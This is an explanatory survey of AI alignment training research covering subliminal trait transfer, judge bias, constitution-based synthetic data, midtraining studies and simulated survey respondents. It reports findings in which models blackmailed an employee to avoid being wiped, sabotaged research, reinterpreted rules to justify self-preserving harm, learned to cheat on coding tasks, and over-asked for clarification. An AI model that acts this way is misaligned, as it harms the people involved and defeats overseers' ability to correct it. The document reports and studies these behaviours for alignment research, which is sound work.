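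Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also found it between models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or architecture, so a shared starting point isn't necessary, though it helps a great deal when the student learns from lists of numbers. When the teacher and student came from the same small model, 97 per cent of students had a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, only 19 per cent did, and their median increase was 0.8 percentage points.

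A shared start no longer helped in another common kind of training, where the student writes ordinary text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each next word. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This transfer is easier to explain, because the teacher assigns probabilities to animal names even when no animal appears in the text. In a related test, excluding animal names from the training signal removed most of the transfer, and nearly all of it when one small model taught a larger one.

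Filtering can also fail for more ordinary reasons. Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* describes training a Gemini model on another Gemini model's answers to 10,000 prompts. The student picked up the teacher's habit of doubting that the year was 2026. Removing the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date made almost no difference. Keeping those prompts but replacing the Gemini answers with answers from other companies' models removed the habit. The two Gemini models had different starting weights, so Google DeepMind treats this as evidence against subliminal learning in the strict sense. Answers that seemed harmless may still have contained mild signs of the habit. Deleting bad examples may therefore achieve less than replacing them with good ones, but developers need a source of good examples to do that.

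### A trait in the judge's choices

In AI feedback, the student usually trains on its own replies, and the judge only chooses between them. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choices alone can transmit a trait. A student with no special preference wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. A judge told to love cats picked the best and worst list, and the researchers trained the student on those pairs. The student's preference for cats rose, and it fell when they swapped the labels.

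Their scoring method made the effect easier to produce. They compared how probable each list was for the judge with and without the instruction to love cats. This isolates the bias, whereas an ordinary judge's score combines a hidden preference with everything else the judge assesses. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used the judge's full score in a standard reinforcement learning setup and found a small amount of transfer in 17 of 48 settings. In a typical case, the relative likelihood of two animal names changed by about 7 per cent, too little to change which animal the student chose when asked. They detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different model families.

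Both studies show that a judge's choices can carry a hidden preference. They are weak evidence that this matters much in Constitutional AI, because the judge in these studies scored lists by the probability it assigned them, while a Constitutional AI judge picks which of two replies better follows a principle. An open preference in the judge, such as the preference for politeness discussed above, is probably a bigger problem.

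### Self-preference and preference leakage

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above other text that people consider equally good. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found it in leading models of the time. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at recognising their own text, the preference strengthened or weakened roughly in proportion.

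A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model compared with a much weaker one could correctly choose its own answer every time and still look biased. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) adds that many earlier studies tested few models, or gave different judges different sets of answers to compare. In mathematics, researchers can tell whether a judge is biased by checking which answer is right. With replies to the daughter, they have to ask people which reply is better, and people may disagree.

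Preference leakage is a similar bias that passes through training data. A judge favours a student because the student learned from the judge or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) measured it by training one copy of a small model on answers by OpenAI's GPT-4o and another on answers by Google's Gemini 1.5, then having both GPT-4o and Gemini compare the two students. If a student wins 60 per cent of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40 per cent when the other teacher does, its average is 50 per cent, and the figure from its own teacher is 20 per cent higher than that average. The leakage score is the average of this excess for the two students.

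The score was 23.6 per cent when the same model taught and judged, 8.9 per cent when the judge was another model in the teacher's series, and 2.8 per cent when the judge came from an older series by the same company. When the teachers supplied only preference labels, as in AI feedback, the score was 5.2 per cent. Leakage was lowest for mathematical questions and higher for subjective ones such as writing. Having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style roughly halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini, so much of the leakage came from style and format.

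However, the score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3. This may mean that neither judge was biased, or that both favored the same kind of answer equally, because the score measures only differences between judges.

### How similar models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice questions with known answers. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. If they had picked at random from the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random picks.

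Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably also agree more often than chance predicts. But the researchers also found that models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A developer who builds a panel from the best available models may therefore get the judges whose errors overlap most. When the researchers used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high, because any mistake they shared with that model counted as correct.

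Advice has no answer key, so researchers can measure only how similar the replies are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, models asked for a metaphor about time gave answers that fell into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that the answers did not form two clusters. They also objected that the original study used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, so much of the similarity came from answering the same question. Some similarity remained after they corrected for this, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. They left open whether the hivemind is real.

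A better comparison is with people answering the same questions. Machidon and colleagues found that models' reasons for moral verdicts resemble each other more than people's do, which supports at least a narrower claim that models are alike.

### Three judges

Suppose a developer asks three judges to label each pair of replies and takes the majority verdict. Each judge is wrong 20 per cent of the time by the standard the developer has in mind. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two judges err or all three do:

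$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104.$$

If the judges err independently, the panel is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time, about half as often as a single judge. If they always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and the second and third judges add nothing. The middle row below is for judges who always give the same verdict on half the pairs and decide independently on the rest.

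| Judges' errors | Majority wrong | All three agree | Unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.4% | 52% | 98.5% |
| Shared on half the pairs | 15.2% | 76% | 86.3% |
| Identical | 20% | 100% | 80% |

As the judges' errors become more alike, the judges agree more often, but their agreement becomes less reliable. A developer can't tell from a high rate of agreement alone whether the judges are accurate or make the same mistakes. For example, three independent judges who are each wrong 2 per cent of the time would be unanimous on 94 per cent of pairs. Three judges who are each wrong 20 per cent of the time would be unanimous just as often if they shared a single verdict on about 88 per cent of pairs and judged the rest independently. The first panel's majority would be wrong on about one pair in 800, and the second panel's on nearly one in five.

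With an answer key, a developer could tell these panels apart in an afternoon. In mathematics, a proof checker can serve as the answer key. If three models accept a proof with the same sign error, Lean still rejects it, because Lean was not trained on the text that misled them.

If three models all choose the cautious reply to the daughter, the developer has no comparable procedure to run. The models may agree because the reply is wise, or because they learned from the same advice columns or from each other's output. Their agreement is decent evidence of what people commonly write about estranged parents, and it is probably reliable when the choice is between sensible advice and an insult. It is much weaker evidence on a question where common opinion may be mistaken or divided.

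### Unrelated models, mixed panels and spot checks

The simplest remedy is to choose a teacher and student built on different base models. This works well against subliminal learning from ordinary text and numbers. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A student built on the same model as the teacher improved from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent accuracy at counting letters, while one built on Nvidia's Nemotron model didn't improve. But Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose. Using different base models also doesn't stop the student from learning views that the teacher states openly, or remove views that both models learned from the same human writing.

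Mixed panels of judges can reduce self-preference and preference leakage, since those biases favour particular models. They also help developers notice problems, because when judges disagree, at least one is wrong or the standard is unclear. But a panel can't reveal an error that all its judges make, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that such errors are common even among models from different companies.

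People can find some of these shared errors, but they need to check unanimous verdicts as well as the pairs on which the judges disagree, because a shared error produces no disagreement. If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong label. Errors on a rare subject are harder to catch. If one prompt in a thousand concerns estranged parents, a sample of the same size has a 74 per cent chance of including no such prompt. The developer would have to suspect a problem with that subject and sample it deliberately. The people checking must also recognise the error, and they may share it, since much of what the models learned about families came from people.

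Reading the data doesn't reveal subliminal learning, because the lists of numbers look ordinary. Developers have to test the trained student, and they need some idea of what to test for. Cloud and colleagues found the student's preference for owls because they had given it to the teacher model and knew to ask about animals.

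## Documents and dialogues generated from a written constitution

In Constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to revise answers and choose between them. Developers now also have models write large amounts of new text from a constitution, and they train the assistant on that text. Some of it is dialogue in which an assistant follows the constitution. The rest is articles, stories and memos about the constitution or about AIs that follow it. Researchers call training on such documents synthetic document training, or midtraining if it comes after pretraining and before the model learns to act as an assistant.

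The constitutions have also grown longer since the short lists of 2022. Anthropic's current constitution for Claude describes a character and gives reasons for its guidance, while OpenAI's Model Spec has relied more on explicit rules. A longer text settles more cases, but it still has to be turned into training examples, and a model now does nearly all of that work.

### Training on scenarios like the test

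*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used this approach to correct a fault in Claude. In tests published in 2025, leading models from several companies sometimes chose to do serious harm in fictional scenarios. In one scenario, a model managing a company's email learns that an employee is about to wipe the model and finds messages revealing that he is having an affair. Claude 4 models, among others, sometimes threatened to expose him.

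The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour had used ordinary chat, with no tools such as email. They think that in an unfamiliar setting, the model took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in that story would. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

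Anthropic first tried training on scenarios much like the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which, according to a model judge, the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. These came to about 30 million tokens (words and word fragments). Although the scenarios closely resembled the tests, training Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts lowered its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22 to 15 per cent.

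Selecting transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's preference model, the reward model it used for RLHF, worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this model, much like Claude at the time, was poor at identifying good behaviour in such scenarios.

They got much better results by changing how Claude wrote the responses. They instructed it, for example, to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, then removed these instructions before training. The assistant still resisted the temptation, as it had in the first set of transcripts, but it spent more of its answer reasoning about its ethical obligations. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1 per cent.

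However, training on scenarios this close to the test made the test less informative about how a model behaves elsewhere. The training did not reduce misbehaviour in an automated audit that covered a wider range of situations. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not Claude Opus 4.5, on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.

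### The "difficult advice" data

The researchers then tried conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The pipeline for generating these conversations has six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into smaller sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
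3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the message and improve it, for example by cutting background that a real user wouldn't include.
5. Have Claude answer, with temporary instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Show a new instance of Claude the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

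Three million tokens of this advice worked about as well on the tests as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model did better in the automated audit. Leaving out step 4 raised the rate of misbehaviour to 2 per cent, an increase within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19 per cent, close to the original 22 per cent.

This final rewrite resembles the critique-and-revise stage of Constitutional AI. Its large effect is surprising, because Claude had already seen part of the constitution when it wrote the first answer. The rewrite adds no outside signal, so the gain probably comes from Claude spending more computation on what the constitution implies.

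Kutasov and colleagues publish one conversation chosen at random. In it, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network its automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. The current limit is 10 per cent, and recent attacks have moved faster than people could approve a response. Claude declines to name a new limit. It says that the decision should also involve operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators, and suggests allowing automatic action where the effects are small and easy to reverse.

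This advice is thoughtful and favours human oversight, but an engineer who thought slow approval was the greater danger might find it evasive. Claude wrote the problem, the question, the answer and the improved answer, and the pipeline has no step in which such an engineer reads the advice.

### Constitution documents and stories

Claude first lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It divides these into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI, and writes several documents for each. A new instance then rewrites each document to fit the constitution better, and the results are scored and the worst removed. Claude is told to include some documents that criticise the constitution, so that the collection resembles real public discussion, but any quotes from Claude must agree with the constitution completely.

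Anthropic also generated stories about AIs that behave well. One set of about 12,000 showed characters setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism and staying calm in hard conversations, often with an inner monologue. None was written to address blackmail, but adding them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological themes matter or whether any stories about kind AIs would work as well.

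The best mixture of documents and stories, followed only by general chat training, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The advantage remained after reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. This shows that later training towards the same behaviour doesn't erase the effect, but it is weak evidence about training towards the opposite behaviour.

Training a model on these documents can bring false statements in them closer to the truth, whereas writing down a false theorem doesn't make it any truer. A generated article stating that Claude would never blackmail anyone is false about a model that does so in 65 per cent of tests, but training on the article makes the model do so less often. A developer therefore has to judge these documents by whether the behaviour they describe would be good, rather than by their accuracy.

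### Identical examples, different values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* how far the documents can determine what a model learns from examples that fit more than one value. Their examples were chats in which an assistant states its preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they favour cheap, widely available food, or because they favour American things.

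The researchers wrote one specification for each explanation and generated a set of documents from it. They trained one copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on each set, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats. The first copy then preferred affordable art, clothes and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions, although the chats had covered none of these subjects.

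According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to explicitly present a behaviour as a consequence of a value. It wasn't enough for both to appear in the same text.

So the method teaches a model whichever standard the developer chooses. Both runs succeeded by their own measure, and nothing in the training could have shown that one value was better. If a company wrote in its constitution that adult children owe their parents continued contact, the same procedure could teach a model to give the daughter cautious advice and explain it well.

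Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, applied the method to concern for animals. They trained a small Llama model on about 3,000 documents that consistently describe such concern as making institutions more efficient and innovative, although the researchers acknowledge that compassion and efficiency can conflict. The model scored 77 per cent on a test of compassionate reasoning, against 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers. The comparison is uneven, because the documents supplied about 27 times as many tokens on the subject. The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

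The cheese result is also less reliable than the original experiment suggests. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated it with six models and measured whether the documents changed what the models learned from the cheese chats, or simply made them more pro-American or thrifty by themselves. If $T(m,f)$ is how strongly a model shows the value, with $m$ and $f$ equal to 1 when it has had the documents and the cheese chats, the quantity of interest is

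$$T(1,1) - T(0,1) - T(1,0) + T(0,0).$$

Suppose a model starts with a score of 40 per cent, and the documents alone raise it to 55 and the chats alone to 45. If the effects add up, the two together give 60 per cent and the formula gives zero. Only a score above 60 shows that the documents changed how the model interpreted the chats. Of the 12 combinations of model and value, six showed a clear positive effect, one a marginal effect and five none. Llama showed a clear effect for American values and none for affordability, while Mistral's Nemo model showed the reverse.

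### Rules and reasons

Li and colleagues also tested their method on scenarios like Anthropic's, in which an agent learns that its company may replace it. They wrote a specification that explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Training on documents about the specification, then fine-tuning on simple conversations, cut harmful behaviour from 68 to 5 per cent in one of Alibaba's Qwen models and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included the assistant's reasoning, reduced it only to 48 and 14 per cent. With enough fine-tuning data, though, the second model did about as well without the documents.

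They then compared three specifications that shared the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another also explained the reasons for them, and the third added many detailed subrules. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harm, for example by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule was meant to prevent. In the first Qwen model, this happened in 20 per cent of cases with bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with reasons.

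This supports Anthropic's view that reasons generalise better than rules alone. But the evidence is a reduction in harmful behaviour in a single family of scenarios, and the study did not test whether the benefit persists after reinforcement learning.

### OpenAI's negative result

Most of this optimism about documents goes back to an experiment on smaller models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that models misbehave partly because their training data contains so much text about AIs that misbehave. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI, and tested them with questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action.

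A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. Adding documents about AIs behaving badly raised this to 51 per cent, and adding documents about AIs behaving well lowered it to 9 per cent. For each question, about 2,800 of the added documents described similar situations. On questions without matching documents, the documents about good behaviour still lowered the rate from 40 to 6 per cent. This rules out simple memorisation, although Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format. After further training as an assistant, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on documents about good behaviour chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

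The fictional documents in OpenAI's midtraining study came from this experiment. OpenAI trained one copy of its model on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AIs, and another on the same number about badly behaved AIs. Both copies then went through the same reasoning training as the comparison model described earlier. The models ranked in the expected order on the questions from Tice and colleagues, with smaller differences, but this order did not hold on more realistic tests. The two copies scored about the same on five of the seven chat tests, and the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better on the test of difficult trade-offs. The average scores of all three models did not differ significantly in tests where they acted as agents.

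OpenAI and Anthropic seem to disagree about whether this kind of training works, but their experiments differed in several ways at once.

| | Kutasov and colleagues | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussions of Claude's constitution, and stories | Scenarios in which AIs choose the aligned action | A sample of Tice and colleagues' documents |
| Amount | Over 300 million tokens in the largest sets | About 5.5 billion tokens | About 340 million tokens |
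| Later training | General chat; in some runs, reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Chat examples and preference pairs, some about safety | Mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training |
| Main tests | Blackmail and other agent scenarios | Two-choice questions | Two-choice questions, chat tests and agent tests |
| Result | Blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent | Misaligned choices fell from 45 to 9 per cent before later training | Small effect on two-choice questions, nothing consistent elsewhere |

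OpenAI's result agrees with that of Tice and colleagues where their tests overlap. The documents affected answers to questions that resembled them. OpenAI's other tests suggest that the effect doesn't extend much beyond such questions, at least after a lot of reasoning training.

The difference from Anthropic's result probably has more to do with the documents' content. Tice and colleagues' documents describe invented AIs in invented situations. Anthropic's documents name Claude, discuss its constitution and give reasons, the kind of explicit connection that mattered in the cheese experiment. OpenAI itself suggests trying documents about a model's own specification. Later training may matter too, since Li and colleagues found that documents and fine-tuning together worked far better than either alone. But Anthropic's drop from 65 to 19 per cent needed only general chat training afterwards,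 so a model can sometimes benefit from documents without many examples of good behaviour.

The two companies' results also agree on blackmail. OpenAI's model trained on text about good AIs did better on that test than the one trained on text about bad AIs, and both did better than the model trained on neither. The results differ mainly on how far the improvement extends. OpenAI's tests of this are more demanding in one respect, because one of them uses conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI's results are a good reason not to assume that stories about well-behaved AIs will improve behaviour in general, but they are weaker evidence against documents about a constitution.

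Another possible explanation for both companies' results is that the documents make a model quicker to recognise that a scenario is a test of its behaviour. OpenAI raises this possibility but did not control for it. Quicker recognition would also explain why documents about bad AIs sometimes improved scores.

### When later training pulls the other way

Assistants get a lot of training after midtraining, and some of it may reward behaviour the constitution forbids. Baines and colleagues studied this in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter that requires work to be shared fairly, regardless of price. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent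 of the time.

The researchers then changed 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 per cent) to favour the cheaper crew over the charter's choice. The model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In conversation it still recalled the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change.

They also left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. Documents raised compliance with these clauses from 19 to 53 per cent in one model and from 26 to 37 per cent in another. This matters because a constitution is most useful in situations that nobody has written an example for.

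When the same team repeated Li and colleagues' experiment on agents facing replacement, the effect of the documents was somewhat more robust. With 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples opposing the specification, one Qwen model's rate of harmful behaviour rose from 6 to 31 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a model that hadn't trained on the documents. With 20 per cent opposing examples, the rate returned to its original level.

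Reinforcement learning can also override a constitution. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an OpenAI open-weight model on documents, examples and rewards based on a constitution. When they then rewarded it for breaking the constitution's rules, for example by cheating on programming tasks, it learned to break them. Changing or removing the reasons given for the rules made little difference. This counts against relying on reasons alone, although the reasons were rather artificial. In one version of the constitution, the reason to avoid harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. A more convincing reason might make the rules harder to override.

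In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to use documents to prevent the broad misalignment that can follow when a model learns to cheat. The documents described cheating on training tasks as acceptable. The model took this view when it discussed cheating, but it still became broadly misaligned after it learned to cheat. An instruction given while the model was learning to cheat, like the one MacDiarmid and colleagues used, did prevent the misalignment. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create new associations predictably but do not easily replace existing ones.

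Kutasov and colleagues write that their methods would not reduce the risk of a model learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating, and that developers also have to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

### Unintended lessons in the Gemini study

Google DeepMind used similar methods in 2026 to give Gemini 3 Flash a short list of desirable traits. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote documents describing Gemini as having these traits and conversations in which it showed them. It then criticised and rewrote its drafts. Training on the conversations improved results on all four safety tests. The documents helped on most of them, but only after weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's other abilities. Early versions of the model could list the traits but did not show them in conversation.

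One of the traits was asking for clarification when a request is unclear. Each training example was reasonable on its own, so someone reading them one at a time would have approved them all. But so many ended in a question that the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the user asked "What is 1+1?"

The researchers therefore had a model read conversations in batches and list recurring patterns, then counted how common each pattern was. Many replies opened by validating the user's feelings. Removing these replies from the training data cut the share of the trained model's replies that opened this way from 26 to 20 per cent. The researchers had suspected that the habit made the model more willing to confirm a user's delusions, but removing the replies made no difference on a test of this.

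This kind of scan can find errors that no single label reveals, and it doesn't need an answer key. But it only shows that a pattern is common. The people who read the scan still have to decide whether an assistant should begin its reply to the daughter by validating her feelings.

### How much control synthetic data gives

These experiments bear on a more ambitious argument for synthetic data, made since at least 2024. Developers know little about what is in the web text that models learn from. If they generated the training data themselves, they could leave out bad behaviour and dangerous knowledge, show the right values in many different situations, test how the model generalises and adjust the data. In the strongest version, nobody could talk the model into bad behaviour, because it would never have learned any, or give it different values, because it would have no way to represent them.

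The cheese experiment supports part of this. A developer can choose what a model does in the training examples and, at least sometimes, which value it learns from them. Anthropic's results show that a small amount of carefully rewritten text can change behaviour a great deal.

Removing material from the training data has helped less than adding good examples. When Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI, misaligned choices fell from 45 to 31 per cent. Adding good examples without removing anything brought them down to 9 per cent, and doing both was no better. The good examples often describe an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it, so a model may benefit from knowing what it should avoid. Nobody in these studies trained a model entirely on designed data, so the results don't refute the strongest version, but they count against its assumption that a model is safest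 when it hasn't learned about bad behaviour.

The method also gives developers less precise control than the argument suggests. Google DeepMind chose every trait on its list and still taught the model to question a sum. The data is also auditable only in principle. Three hundred million tokens are roughly 225 million words, which would take one person more than seven years to read full-time. A hundred people could read them in about a month, but most of the errors described here would not show up in any single document.

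The argument also assumes that developers know which values they want. Better control makes that choice matter more, because it removes some of the accidental variety that might have limited the effects of a mistake.

### What "aligned" measures

In Anthropic's pipeline, people wrote the constitution and instructions and chose the tests. Claude wrote the scenarios, questions and answers, rewrote the answers, and scored the documents. An "aligned" answer is therefore one that a particular version of Claude judged closest to a section of Anthropic's text. For much of the work that version was Claude Sonnet 4, which itself misbehaved in 22 per cent of the tests.

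The blackmail tests give us some confidence in the result. Anyone can read the email a model sends and see whether it contains a threat, and almost everyone agrees that it shouldn't. These tests also showed that Claude's rewritten answers were better training data than the preference model's selections. Without the tests, the researchers would have had two model-made standards and no good way to choose between them.

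Advice to the daughter has no such test. If step 6 gave Claude a section about people's right to make their own decisions, it would probably strengthen the supportive reply. Given a section about users' long-term well-being, it might make the same reply more cautious. The result could then depend on which section Claude happened to get, even though the whole constitution might say how to weigh the two. Google DeepMind had a similar problem when it generated data from a short list of traits, because the data forced the traits into conversations where they didn't belong. Its most successful document also explained how to trade off the traits and when not to follow them.

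Shared errors can affect the grading too. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers. A high score there shows that the student learned to reason about animals in a way that Gemini rates highly, which is some evidence of compassion but not an independent check.

Li and colleagues propose using midtraining to compare constitutions by experiment, which would be better than relying on philosophical argument alone. The method works well for finding out how to word a standard that people already accept, such as a ban on blackmail. But suppose two drafts disagree about family duty. Researchers could train a model on each and measure how reliably it follows that draft. A draft that always recommended reconciliation might well score higher, because a rule without exceptions is easier to learn.

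## How closely simulated people match real ones

In the pipelines described so far, a model often writes the user's side of the conversation too. Claude wrote the user messages for Anthropic's advice data, and using them assumes that they resemble what real users write. Other developers use simulated users to test their assistants and label replies. These are language models prompted or trained to write, react or rate as a person would.

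Researchers can test this assumption by asking the person being simulated and comparing the two answers. A simulated version of the daughter might take a cautious reply well when the real daughter would resent it, and the comparison would show that. It wouldn't settle which reply is better for her, but a developer who can't find out what is right can at least check whether the simulated verdict matches any real person's.

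### Opinions

Survey answers are the simplest thing to simulate. Researchers often use a digital twin, which is a model that answers as one particular person after reading a profile of them. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) describes an experiment by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, that tested whether surveys of digital twins could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. The twins did a poor job, and their errors were especially bad for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

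*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), another part of the same report, found that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. A pull towards each group's most common answer could cause both errors. Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another favour a policy. A model that gives every simulated person the most common answer for their group will report 100 per cent and 0 per cent, which widens the gap from 15 points to 100 and removes all disagreement within each group. Real simulators are less extreme, but a weaker pull has the same two effects. If 83 per cent of adults in the daughter's country would approve of the supportive reply, such a simulator could leave out the views of the other 17 per cent before any training begins.

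In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report four experiments they ran for the polling firm Verasight. A system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions it missed by as much as 12.8 points, and newer models and more data didn't help. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this result. But the pattern is what we would expect if the models partly recall published polls, since pollsters ask about the president every week. It is a problem for anyone simulating opinions about AI behaviour, because hardly any pollsters have asked questions such as whether an assistant should support an estrangement.

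The same firm, Verasight, tested synthetic surveys and real polls against the 2026 election results, which are independent of both. In *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points across 14 races, while averages of real polls from the same day missed it by 6.4. (Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight.) The real polls did better, but a two-point difference over 14 races is modest.

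Twins do much worse at predicting individuals. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then compared each twin with its human in 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The average correlation was 0.20, which accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model with no information about the person, even though they were built from far more answers than most developers will ever have from a user.

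### PRISM-X: 530 people and their twins

A survey answer is a single click, whereas feedback on an assistant involves holding a conversation and judging it. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared people and simulators on this whole task. In 2023, for a dataset called PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries had rated chatbot replies, described their values, and written a few sentences on how they wanted an AI to behave. Two years later the researchers brought back 530 of them, from 52 countries, to judge four models built on Meta's Llama:

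- an ordinary Llama with no extra training;
- a version trained on the pooled PRISM ratings;
- a personalised version, trained on the same ratings with a small set of learned numbers for each participant;
- a Llama that had a description of the participant in its prompt.

Each participant talked to all four models side by side, without knowing which was which, and then ranked them. They did this four times: once about anything they liked, once about their values, once about something controversial, and once about their emotional wellbeing.

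OpenAI's GPT-4o then simulated each participant, using their demographic details and what they had written about themselves. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's four real conversations and ranked them. In the other, it received the same instructions as the participant, held its own conversations with the four models, and ranked those.

People ranked the personalised model first, followed by the pooled one, the ordinary one and the one with the description in its prompt. The twins that held their own conversations produced the same order. Twins that read the real conversations swapped the top two, which people had also found hard to separate. Kirk and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gives each Llama a "worth" based on its rankings. The worths from simulated rankings correlated with those from human rankings at 0.98 for twins that held conversations and 0.99 for twins that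 read them.

These correlations rest on only four points, and reply length could explain much of the agreement. The prompted model's first replies averaged 262 characters, the ordinary model's 306, and the two specially trained models' 355. People and twins favoured longer replies to about the same degree. Ranking the models by reply length alone would therefore have put them in nearly the right order.

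To compare individual rankings, Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's tau. Four models form six pairs. If $C$ is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{6}.$$

Suppose a participant ranks the models A, B, C, D from best to worst, and her twin ranks them A, C, D, B. They agree on four pairs (A above B, A above C, A above D, and C above D) and disagree on two (B against C and B against D), so tau is $(4-2)/6$, or about 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give $-1$, and random guessing averages 0.

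People aren't perfectly consistent either. The participants had also scored each conversation out of 100, and the average tau between the ranking implied by a person's scores and the ranking they gave directly was 0.57. Kirk and colleagues treat 0.57 as the best a simulator could be expected to do.

| Compared with the person's ranking | Average tau | Pairs in the same order, out of 6 | Favourite identified |
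|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0 | 3.0 | 25% |
| Twin that held its own conversations | 0.11 | 3.3 | 32.3% |
| Twin that read the person's conversations | 0.22 | 3.7 | 40.1% |
| The person's own scores | 0.57 | 4.7 | 68.8% |

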